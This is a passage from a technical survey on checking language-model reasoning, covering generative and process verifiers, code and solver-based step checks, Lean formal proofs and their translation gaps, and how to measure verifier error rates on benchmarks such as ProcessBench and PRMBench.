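Zhao and colleagues scored each solution by averaging 50 yes-or-no verdicts. On one problem from the 2024 AIME, Gemini 1.5 Pro found the correct answer in one of 200 attempts, while 124 attempts gave the same wrong answer. The correct solution scored 98%, the most common wrong answer 36%, and the best-scoring wrong answer 76%. With 50 verdicts, a score of 76% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 98%. With five verdicts, the standard error would be about 19 points. This method chose the right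 answer on eight of the exam's 15 problems, compared with four for majority voting. When scores were nearly equal, the system also compared solutions side by side, because disagreements between solutions help locate errors.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, extract more information from each critique. Their verifier rates an attempt on a scale of 20 levels, and the system computes the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

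R = (1/CK) Σ p(v) φ(v)

Here v is a rating token, p(v) is its probability and φ(v) is its numerical value. The sum runs over all ratings, K repeated checks and C criteria, such as whether the attempt meets the specification and whether its logs are free of errors. Suppose a model rates one attempt 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, and rates another 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. A system that keeps only the most likely rating gives both attempts a 5, while weighting the ratings by probability gives averages of 4.6 and 4.9.

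The paper's detailed example compares a correct and a failed attempt to speed up a database query, judged 100 times. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, the correct attempt won 12 comparisons, lost none and tied 88. With weighted averages on the 20-level scale, it won 77 and lost 23. Part of this gain comes from counting ties differently, since settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have given it about 56 wins. The remaining improvement, from 56 to 77, comes from information that whole-number ratings discard.

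Repeating a check reduces random variation but not consistent bias. On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, Kwok and colleagues found that going from one check to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with smaller gains as checks were added. They attribute the shrinking gains to errors that the checks share on hard examples. Averaging scores from three different criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any single criterion. With a fixed number of checks, a designer may therefore get better results by using different criteria than by repeating the same one.

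The verifier judges whole attempts rather than single steps. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

### Training a model to write critiques

Reasoning models are unreliable at checking steps without further training. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could shift the score by 3 to 4 points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the given solution. Others got stuck in loops and ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Accurate critiques by a 14-billion-parameter model were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

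Their remedy, ThinkPRM, needs little training data. They used the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to critique solutions from PRM800K, and kept a critique only if it had the right format, stayed under a length limit and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels, and trained reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to imitate the critiques. Training the largest model took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

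For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary PRMs from the same base models on all 712,000 labels. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat its counterpart by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with the first wrong step marked. Outside mathematics, it beat its counterpart by 8% on a set of physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. When both were allowed the same number of tokens, ThinkPRM beat the untrained judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench.

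The figure of 1% of the labels is accurate. Those 8,000 labels were used to filter out critiques with wrong verdicts. The base models could already reason at length, and a larger model wrote the critiques they imitated, so the result doesn't show that 8,000 labels alone can teach a model to check mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered data may still include critiques that reach the right verdicts for bad reasons.

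GenPRM, another generative verifier from 2025, is trained similarly but uses rollouts instead of human labels to filter the critiques. TIPS, the method of *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, uses neither step labels nor a larger model's critiques. For each solution, the model writes several critiques, each ending with step verdicts and a prediction of whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction counts towards the reward. Training then makes every token in the critiques with above-average rewards more likely, including the step verdicts, even though nothing checks them.

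The table shows average error-location scores on ProcessBench from that paper.

| Verifier | Training signal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM, 7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | Critiques filtered by human labels | 59.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Critiques filtered by rollouts | 77.6 |
| Ordinary PRM, 72B | Rollouts and a language-model judge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None, prompted only | 60.3 |
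| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 final-answer labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted only | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | None, prompted only | 87.9 |

The ThinkPRM row is hard to reconcile with the results of Khalifa and colleagues. They report that training raised their smallest model's scores by more than 70 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench and that their 14-billion-parameter model did best, so the larger model must have scored above 70 there. The TIPS paper reports 53.9 and 52.9 for it on the same parts. The two teams probably measured different things. The ThinkPRM paper refers to an overall label for each critique, which suggests that it scored whether a solution contains an error, an easier task than naming the first wrong step. Scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.

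The gain from TIPS is large, and a control experiment suggests that it is specific to checking. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a sister model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to solve problems. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its error-location score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS raised the error-location score to 77.7 and left AIME accuracy unchanged.

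Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. It shows that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the written critique Z gives about the step labels Y, beyond what the model's initial reading R contains. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the critique, H(P) is a penalty that depends on the error rate P of the outcome predictions, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. An outcome is either right or wrong, so the right side cannot exceed one bit. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The theorem could therefore hold for a verifier that can detect that a solution is wrong but cannot tell where the error is.

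During TIPS training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its error-location score peaked early and then declined. Gains were smaller for agents using tools, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score for finding the first wrong action rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined 60 critiques written by the TIPS-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 cases. It also explained the error accurately in 38 of those, but its explanation was faulty in the other nine, or about one in five. A generator that uses such critiques to revise a solution will therefore probably receive some wrong advice.

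### Generating, checking and revising proofs

Written critiques suit proofs because many proofs have no final answer to compare with a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes, criticises and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Its verifier summarises the problems it finds and scores the proof 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and training rewarded the verifier for matching their scores.

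This reward gives a verifier full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the flaws it describes. To fix this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's critiques and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this could overstate the improvement because the verifier was trained to raise that rating. The verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

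Checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw, so the team labelled new proofs automatically. The system writes many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every reported problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a score of 1. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. OSVerify, a proof-checking agent described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), divides the work similarly, with one agent proposing errors and another validating them.

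The generator also learns to assess its own proofs. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which depends on the assessment's accuracy and the meta-verifier's rating of it. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the assessment acknowledges the failure and explains it well, and 0 if the assessment rates the proof as perfect.

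For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each. It selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report problems. It then writes a revised proof for each proof-critique pair. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Mathematicians graded the best-scoring proof for each problem and accepted full solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, they gave the system 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human participant. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on most of the other problems the model had pointed out real flaws in its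 own proof, so its critiques largely agreed with the experts. But 24 problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof would pass all 64 checks, especially since one model wrote all the critiques and may miss the same flaw every time.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same kind of loop to research problems. It builds on Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model, and according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) it passes work between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. That paper credits it with tackling four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help. It also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose human solutions had not yet been published. *Turing Agent* (2026) adds that Aletheia searches the literature as it works. These successes show that the loop can produce new mathematics, but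 judging the verifier would also require knowing how many wrong proofs it approved.

An undetected error can do more damage in systems that store intermediate results. In one called Danus, several parallel workers share a collection of facts that a separate language model has reviewed. *Turing Agent* points out that such a review is different from formal proof checking. If the reviewer accepts a false lemma, every worker can build on it.

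### The dispute over self-checking

Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that the models then available did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the error. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Tyen and colleagues in which models often missed mistakes but could correct them once told where they were.

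The finding still largely held in 2025 for models that review their work as they write. In the reasoning traces that Kang and colleagues studied, these reviews rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Shao and colleagues saw the same weakness in proofs. Before they trained their proof generator to assess itself, it tended to judge its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it didn't criticize its own work as strictly.

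After training on the verifier's scores, however, the generator improved its proofs over as many as seven rounds of revision based on its own reviews, and the proofs it rated highest were better than its average. The team measured these results with its own verifier, but the experts' competition grades support them. The results don't quite refute the 2023 claim, because the generator still needed outside feedback during training, from human scores and a separate verifier. The finished model could work without that feedback.

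A model can also check its own solutions without special training if it does so in a new conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated and judged all the solutions in the experiment where careful checking solved eight AIME problems and majority voting solved four. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes a pipeline that alternates checking and revision using off-the-shelf models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025, far more than the same models solved without it. Both systems use much more computation than generating a single answer, and the first only selects among finished solutions without repairing them. However, they show that a model can recognise mistakes it failed to notice while writing.

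Being better at solving problems doesn't guarantee being better at checking them, so anyone choosing a model as a checker should test how well it checks. Without TIPS training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 80% of the 2026 AIME problems and the Instruct version solved 53%, but the Instruct version scored slightly higher at locating errors, with 63.8 against 60.3.

Within one model family, the stronger checker did help. Zhao and colleagues had either Gemini 1.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash judge 200 solutions that Pro had written for each problem.

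| Method of choosing Pro's answer | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Flash as checker | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| Pro as checker | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Pro judged its own solutions better than the weaker Flash did on all four tests. Flash still beat majority voting on three of them, though by only one problem on LiveBench Math, and did slightly worse than majority voting on MATH. A checker from another company can also help, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on Terminal-Bench by improving on GPT-5.5's average attempt. Neither experiment separates the effect of the checker's skill from that of its independence from the generator. Doing so would require the generator and an equally good checker from another model family to judge the same solutions.

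## Checking steps with code, solvers and proof assistants

A language model that checks a calculation can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. For some steps, a program can do the check instead. A fluent but wrong explanation doesn't affect the program's result, which is normally the same on every run. But a person or, more often, a language model must first translate the step from ordinary language into a form the program can process.

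| Kind of claim | Example | Tool | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 37 × 2 = 74 | Code interpreter | The stated result matches the computed one |
| Logical inference | Every invoice is late, so this one is late | Solver | No case makes the premises true and the conclusion false |
| Program | This function sorts a list | Tests | The function gives the expected output on the tested inputs |
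| Theorem | There are infinitely many primes | Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the system's axioms |

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a problem says that x is positive and x² = 9, and a trace contains the step "Since x² = 9, x = 3." A system with a solver can check the step as follows:

1. It collects the premises from the problem and the earlier steps: x² = 9 and x > 0.
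2. It writes the claim as a formula: x = 3.
3. It asks the solver whether the premises can all be true together, because any claim at all follows from contradictory premises.
4. It asks for a case where the premises hold and the claim fails, meaning x² = 9, x > 0 and x ≠ 3.
5. If no such case exists, the step is valid. If the solver finds one, that case is a counterexample.

Here the solver finds no counterexample, so the step passes. If the translation had left out x > 0, the solver would have returned x = −3 and the system would have rejected a correct step. If the translation had added x > 0 when the problem didn't include it, the system would have accepted a wrong step. In both cases the solver's result is correct for the formula it was given, and the error comes from the translation. A solver can also run out of time, which leaves the step unchecked.

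### Filtering solutions by running code

Small models check arithmetic much more accurately when they run code. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, judge whether calculations that added and subtracted three to ten three-digit numbers were correct. The wrong results were within 5% of the right ones. The model's accuracy dropped sharply as the calculations grew longer, but having it write and run a short program prevented most of the drop.

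Their system, T1, uses this idea to filter complete solutions. For each candidate, the model writes four Python programs that should print "True" if the solution is right, and the system discards the candidate if none of them prints it. A PRM or a generative verifier scores the rest. The system then adds up the scores of candidates that share a final answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

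The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when Llama-3.2-1B wrote 64 solutions to each.

| Method of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 45.8% |
| Generative verifier | 45.4% |
| Generative verifier, two stages without code | 46.0% |
| Code filter and generative verifier | 50.6% |
| PRM | 47.4% |
| Code filter alone | 52.4% |
| Code filter and PRM | 53.2% |

In the third row, which serves as a control, a second round of checking without code adds almost nothing. Most of the gain comes from the code filter, which did better alone than with the generative verifier. The paper also reports that the 1-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model had 64 attempts at each problem and the larger model had one.

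The precision and recall that Kang, Jeong and Cho report imply that the code filter cut the generative verifier's false-accept rate from about 18% to 8%. The true-accept rate fell from 78% to 74%. The filter added relatively little compute, because the programs took 611 tokens per solution on average, compared with 4,431 for the critiques. Adding the programs to a PRM, which writes no text, roughly doubles the total compute, and with few candidates the PRM did better without them.

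In one example, the generator had to solve (3x − 9)/2 = x + 37. It wrote 374 instead of doubling 37 to get 74, and ended with x = 383. The generative verifier approved every step. The program solved the original equation, got 83, and rejected the solution. It did not check the steps, so it could not show which one was wrong. A model that can write such a program could use the program's answer directly, but T1 uses it only to reject candidates.

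The programs can also be wrong. One rejected the correct answer 3√3/4, which the paper attributes to a comparison between two forms of the same expression. A more likely cause is that the program divided 27 by 16 with ordinary Python division, which turned an exact fraction into a decimal, so the square root was rounded and could not equal the exact expression. The code filter also lowered accuracy on geometry and on the hardest problems, where calculation is less often the main difficulty. The filter's advantage shrank with larger generative verifiers but did not disappear.

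### Returning a counterexample instead of a score

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, presented at a conference in August 2026) checks individual steps and reports what is wrong with them. It translates each step into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, once following the text closely and once after restating the step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions. If the two translations disagree, or if a small rewording consistent with the text makes the failure disappear, the system attributes the failure to the translation rather than the reasoning.

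Steps that pass this comparison go through the two tests from the worked example, for contradictory premises and for counterexamples. For a failed step, SymDiag returns its position, a type of error and the evidence, which can be a counterexample, a set of statements that contradict each other, or a missing premise. In the example without x > 0, the generator would receive the counterexample x = −3, which also fits the premises. The generator then either edits the failed step or rewrites everything from the earliest failure onwards, for up to four rounds.

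Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 human-audited traces, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It had to separate traces with a correct answer and no verifiable defect from all others. SymDiag scored 70.7 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On every dataset it outperformed the alternatives, including a panel of language-model judges running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. Models that received SymDiag's feedback also improved more over the repair rounds than models that received the judges' critiques, so help from the stronger model cannot fully explain the improvement. SymDiag still makes many errors at an F1 of 70.7, and with 30 traces per dataset, the results for single subjects are imprecise.

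Translating steps into Prolog remains the weak point. At first, only 53.4% of cases passed the system's internal checks, rising to 81.4% after three rounds of correction. What the paper calls translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero over the same rounds, but this category includes only faulty Prolog syntax. A program can run without errors and still misstate the step. Comparing two translations catches some of these mistakes, but the same model writes both and may misread a sentence the same way in each.

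The errors SymDiag found also varied with the size of the generator. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters often made arithmetic mistakes or left out premises. A 20-billion-parameter model made few arithmetic mistakes but more often applied rules that do not exist. SymDiag assigned these categories itself. If they are right, running calculations will catch a smaller share of the errors as generators improve, and checking inferences will matter more.

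### Searching for a proof that a computer can check

A proof assistant checks complete mathematical arguments. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the statement from the worked example looks like this:

`theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x * x = 9) (hx : 0 < x) : x = 3`

The text before the last colon declares a real number x and the two premises, and the text after it is the claim. A proof must follow. Lean's small trusted core, called the kernel, checks each inference and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

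A prover can use this check while it searches. Lean displays the remaining goals, and the model proposes a *tactic*, a command that closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. If the tactic is invalid, Lean returns an error and the prover tries another; otherwise, the prover continues from the new goals. It can also keep several unfinished proofs and choose which to extend. Other provers write a whole proof at once and repair it using Lean's error messages. Wolfram's *AI for Mathematics* describes this loop as a main line of recent work.

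Unless Lean's kernel has a bug, extra attempts raise coverage without letting an invalid proof through. But Lean does not check whether a valid step is useful. Suppose a and b are odd and the goal is to show that a + b is even. A tactic may replace this goal with two new ones, showing that a is even and that b is even. The step is valid because two even numbers have an even sum, but both new goals are false, so the proof cannot be completed this way. Provers therefore need to estimate how promising each unfinished proof is to decide which to extend.

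### Formal proofs in 2026

Provers improved quickly in 2026. In early June, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems with 45 solved. By early September, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264. The list of problems probably grew in between, so the two numbers do not measure the rate of progress. Companies submit their own solutions, and the leaderboard does not show how much computation each solution took.

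On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that a model generated the arguments and that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the formal proofs.

The release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, according to OpenAI's description, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints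 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Until mathematicians have checked those arguments, readers have only OpenAI's claim that the results are correct.

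### What a passed check leaves open

A valid proof can answer the wrong question. Suppose someone asks whether any whole number stays the same when you subtract 1 from it. The answer is no. A translator might write the question in Lean as

`∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n`

which looks like "there is a natural number n with n − 1 = n". Lean accepts a proof of this with n = 0. Its natural numbers have no negative values, and its developers defined subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The proof is valid, but it concerns a different kind of subtraction. With integers in place of natural numbers, the statement would be false and no proof would pass. A long search makes such slips more dangerous, because a prover that fails to prove the intended statement may still find a way to prove the accidental one.

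A formal proof can also be correct but differ from the written argument it accompanies, in which case Lean has not checked that argument. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that they do not match. In the part around Lemma 8.6, the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than OpenAI's paper does. A proof under stronger conditions covers fewer cases, so it does not establish the lemma as written.

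Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, still believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen and OpenAI are both right, the theorem is proved, but the paper's reasoning remains unchecked. The same can happen with any reasoning trace, because a formal proof of the final answer does not validate the steps the model wrote to reach it.

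The pipeline in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) looks for commands and added axioms that could let an unproved claim through, such as "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Where Lean's mathematical library lacks a concept, the proof lists the missing facts as named assumptions to show readers what the result depends on. One model then translates the Lean statement back into literal English and is instructed to keep any discrepancies rather than fix them. Another model compares this translation with the original, checking for changed conclusions, missing conditions and assumptions that nothing can satisfy, which would make the theorem vacuously true.

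The final comparison again depends on a language model. If translation turns 5% of wrong steps into provable statements, and the comparison misses half of them, the system can accept 2.5% of wrong steps even with a perfect kernel. Builders therefore need to measure errors from the original sentence to the final verdict.

A simpler problem with tests of code is that they can miss errors. A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but the wrong one for 2100. It passes unless the tests include a year like 2100. A search over many candidate programs can therefore favour wrong ones that happen to pass weak tests.

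Many claims about the world have no useful formal version. A solver can check that a diagnosis follows from stated symptoms and rules, but not that the patient has those symptoms. For factual questions, Kang, Jeong and Cho replaced the Python programs with three retrieved Wikipedia abstracts, which a model compared with the solution. Any statement that the abstracts neither confirmed nor contradicted counted as correct. The gains were less stable than in mathematics. They grew when GPT-4o wrote reference documents for each question, so document quality limited the check. A system that mixes these methods should record which steps a program verified, which a model judged, and which went unchecked, because a single "passed" label would hide the difference.

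## Testing a step verifier before relying on it

Trained and prompted verifiers, which judge the steps that no program can check, sometimes make mistakes. A developer can run a verifier on traces in which experts have already located the errors to measure how often it is wrong.

### A test procedure

1. Sample several hundred traces from the generator that the system will use, on the kinds of problem it will face.
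2. Have several experts read each trace independently and mark the first wrong step, or mark the trace as sound. Agree beforehand on how to treat gaps, needless steps and mistakes that the trace later corrects.
3. Set aside half of the problems, with all their traces, for the final measurement.
4. Use the other half to choose the threshold for accepting a step.
5. On the problems set aside, measure how often the verifier finds the first wrong step of a flawed trace and how often it objects to a sound one.

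Results from one generator are a poor guide to a verifier's accuracy on another. According to the reward-model survey by Liu and colleagues, accuracy can drop significantly when the subject, difficulty or even the format of the traces changes. Verifiers may also accept more wrong answers from a stronger generator, so they need to be retested for each new generator.

Finding the first error is hard for people too. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and gave them reference solutions, because even doctoral students hesitated over competition problems. Three annotators judged each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Dropping disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier than real use.

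The number of traces limits the precision of the result. If a verifier passes 90% of sound traces, the standard error is 3 percentage points when the test includes 100 sound traces and 1.5 when it includes 400. The same labelled traces can later help plan how much computation to spend.

### What each metric hides

The error-location score in the earlier comparisons is ProcessBench's F1, the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b) of two accuracies. Here a is the share of flawed traces in which the verifier identifies exactly the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound traces in which it reports no errors. A verifier that approves every trace gets an F1 of zero because a is zero. The F1 reported earlier for SymDiag combines precision and recall instead, so F1 scores aren't always comparable.

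Verifiers with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. On olympiad problems, GPT-4o had an F1 of 51.4, and a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K had an F1 of 50.7. GPT-4o identified the first error in 46% of flawed solutions but also reported errors in 42% of sound ones. The PRM identified the first error in only 36% of flawed solutions but reported errors in just 13% of sound ones.

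Accuracy on flawed traces counts flagging the wrong step the same as missing the error entirely. Which step the verifier flags doesn't matter if the system discards the whole trace after any flag. But if the system resumes from the last accepted step, flagging too late leaves the error in place, while flagging too early only makes the system redo some work.

How often a verifier is right when it flags a trace depends on how common errors are, as well as on its accuracy on flawed and sound traces. Suppose a verifier flags 80% of flawed traces and 10% of sound ones. If half of all traces are flawed, 89% of the traces it flags will be flawed, but if only 5% are flawed, that share falls to 30%.

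A verifier is *calibrated* if 90% of the steps it scores at 0.9 are correct, 60% of those it scores at 0.6 are correct, and so on. But if 95% of all steps are correct, a verifier that scores every step at 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

The *area under the ROC curve* measures how well a verifier's scores separate correct steps from wrong ones. The curve plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A verifier with a high area can still have a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of correct steps score below every wrong step and the other 95% score above every wrong step. The area is 0.95, but any threshold that rejects even one wrong step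 also rejects at least 5% of the correct ones.

### False alarms over many steps

If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, a flag on a long trace is almost no evidence of an error. If the rejections are independent, a correct trace of 50 steps passes with probability 0.95^50, or 8%, and the verifier flags at least one step in the other 92% of cases. The table shows the share of fully correct traces that the verifier flags at different rates of wrong rejection.

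| Correct steps wrongly rejected | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

Verifiers therefore look better on benchmarks with short solutions than they would on long traces. The PRM that flagged 13% of sound olympiad solutions was checking solutions that averaged 8.7 steps, which corresponds to flagging about 1.5% of steps. At the same per-step rate, it would flag 54% of sound 50-step traces.

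How strict the threshold should be depends on what the system does after an alarm. In the earlier calculation of compounding errors, the same 5% false-alarm rate did little harm because the system only resampled the rejected step. If the system instead discards the trace or sends it to a person, a false alarm wastes the whole trace or the person's time. To keep false alarms to 10% of sound 50-step traces, the false-alarm rate must then be about 0.2% per step.

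A developer can set such a threshold directly from whole traces by taking the lowest step score in each sound trace of the tuning set and placing the threshold so that 10% of these scores fall below it. This method doesn't assume that false alarms are independent, and they may cluster in a few difficult traces. The tuning traces need to be as long as those the system will check. If the resulting threshold catches too few flawed traces, the verifier isn't good enough for that job.

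Another way to reduce false alarms is to check every rejected step a second time and reject it only if both checks do. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct steps, both reject only 0.25% of them, and the share of correct 50-step traces with at least one false alarm falls from 92% to 12%. But if each check catches 80% of wrong steps, requiring both to reject a step lowers the share caught to 64%.

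*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) takes the opposite approach for advanced proofs, where missing a flaw is the greater danger. Its pipeline checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks pass. With this rule, the pipeline scored 82.1 on what the paper calls "Rough F1" and outperformed a GPT-5.5 baseline. But false alarms accumulate across the checks. If each check independently rejected 5% of sound proofs, the pipeline would reject 34% of them.

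Thresholds also transfer poorly between easy and hard problems. When Zheng and colleagues chose a threshold for Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM, on school problems, the model passed only 32% of sound olympiad solutions. It passed 48% when they chose the threshold on the olympiad problems themselves, but that figure is optimistic because they tuned and tested on the same data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also selects both the threshold and the classification method on ProcessBench's school problems, so its results on those problems are likely to be too favourable.

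### ProcessBench and its scores

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, ranging from school exercises in GSM8K to olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Because paragraph lengths varied widely, Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the step boundaries before annotation. They selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

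The table gives F1 scores, with the first five rows from the launch in December 2024.

| Verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPRM, 14B (2026) | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

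At launch, every verifier did worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, and PRMs trained on labels from rollouts declined most. The prompted models had the advantage of writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Most models were also better at recognising a sound solution than at locating an error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same pattern.

The last row shows the generative verifier from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's comparison, o1-mini still has the highest score, 87.9, and the small TIPS-trained model described earlier comes close with 85.2. The comparison includes none of the frontier reasoning models of 2026, so a current model might score higher. The solutions are also old and short. Even among flawed olympiad solutions, only about a third have ten or more steps.

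### PRMBench and the errors that verifiers miss

ProcessBench measures whether a verifier finds an error, but not which kinds of error it finds. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this with planted errors of known types. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include one of eight kinds of flaw. A ninth category contains only correct alternative solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and judged over 92% of the changes valid.

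The PRMBench score averages two F1 values, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. Random guessing scores about 50. When the benchmark was released, the best models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini, scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a small part of it. Human volunteers scored 83.8. The 14-billion-parameter GPRM has since reached 74.6. Some of its training examples came from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. This overlap explains little of the result, since a smaller version of GPRM scored 72.9 before the training stage that included these examples and 73.9 after it.

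| Planted flaw | Qwen PRM, 72B (2025) | GPRM, 14B (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.4 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular argument | 58.8 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| Omitted condition | 60.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
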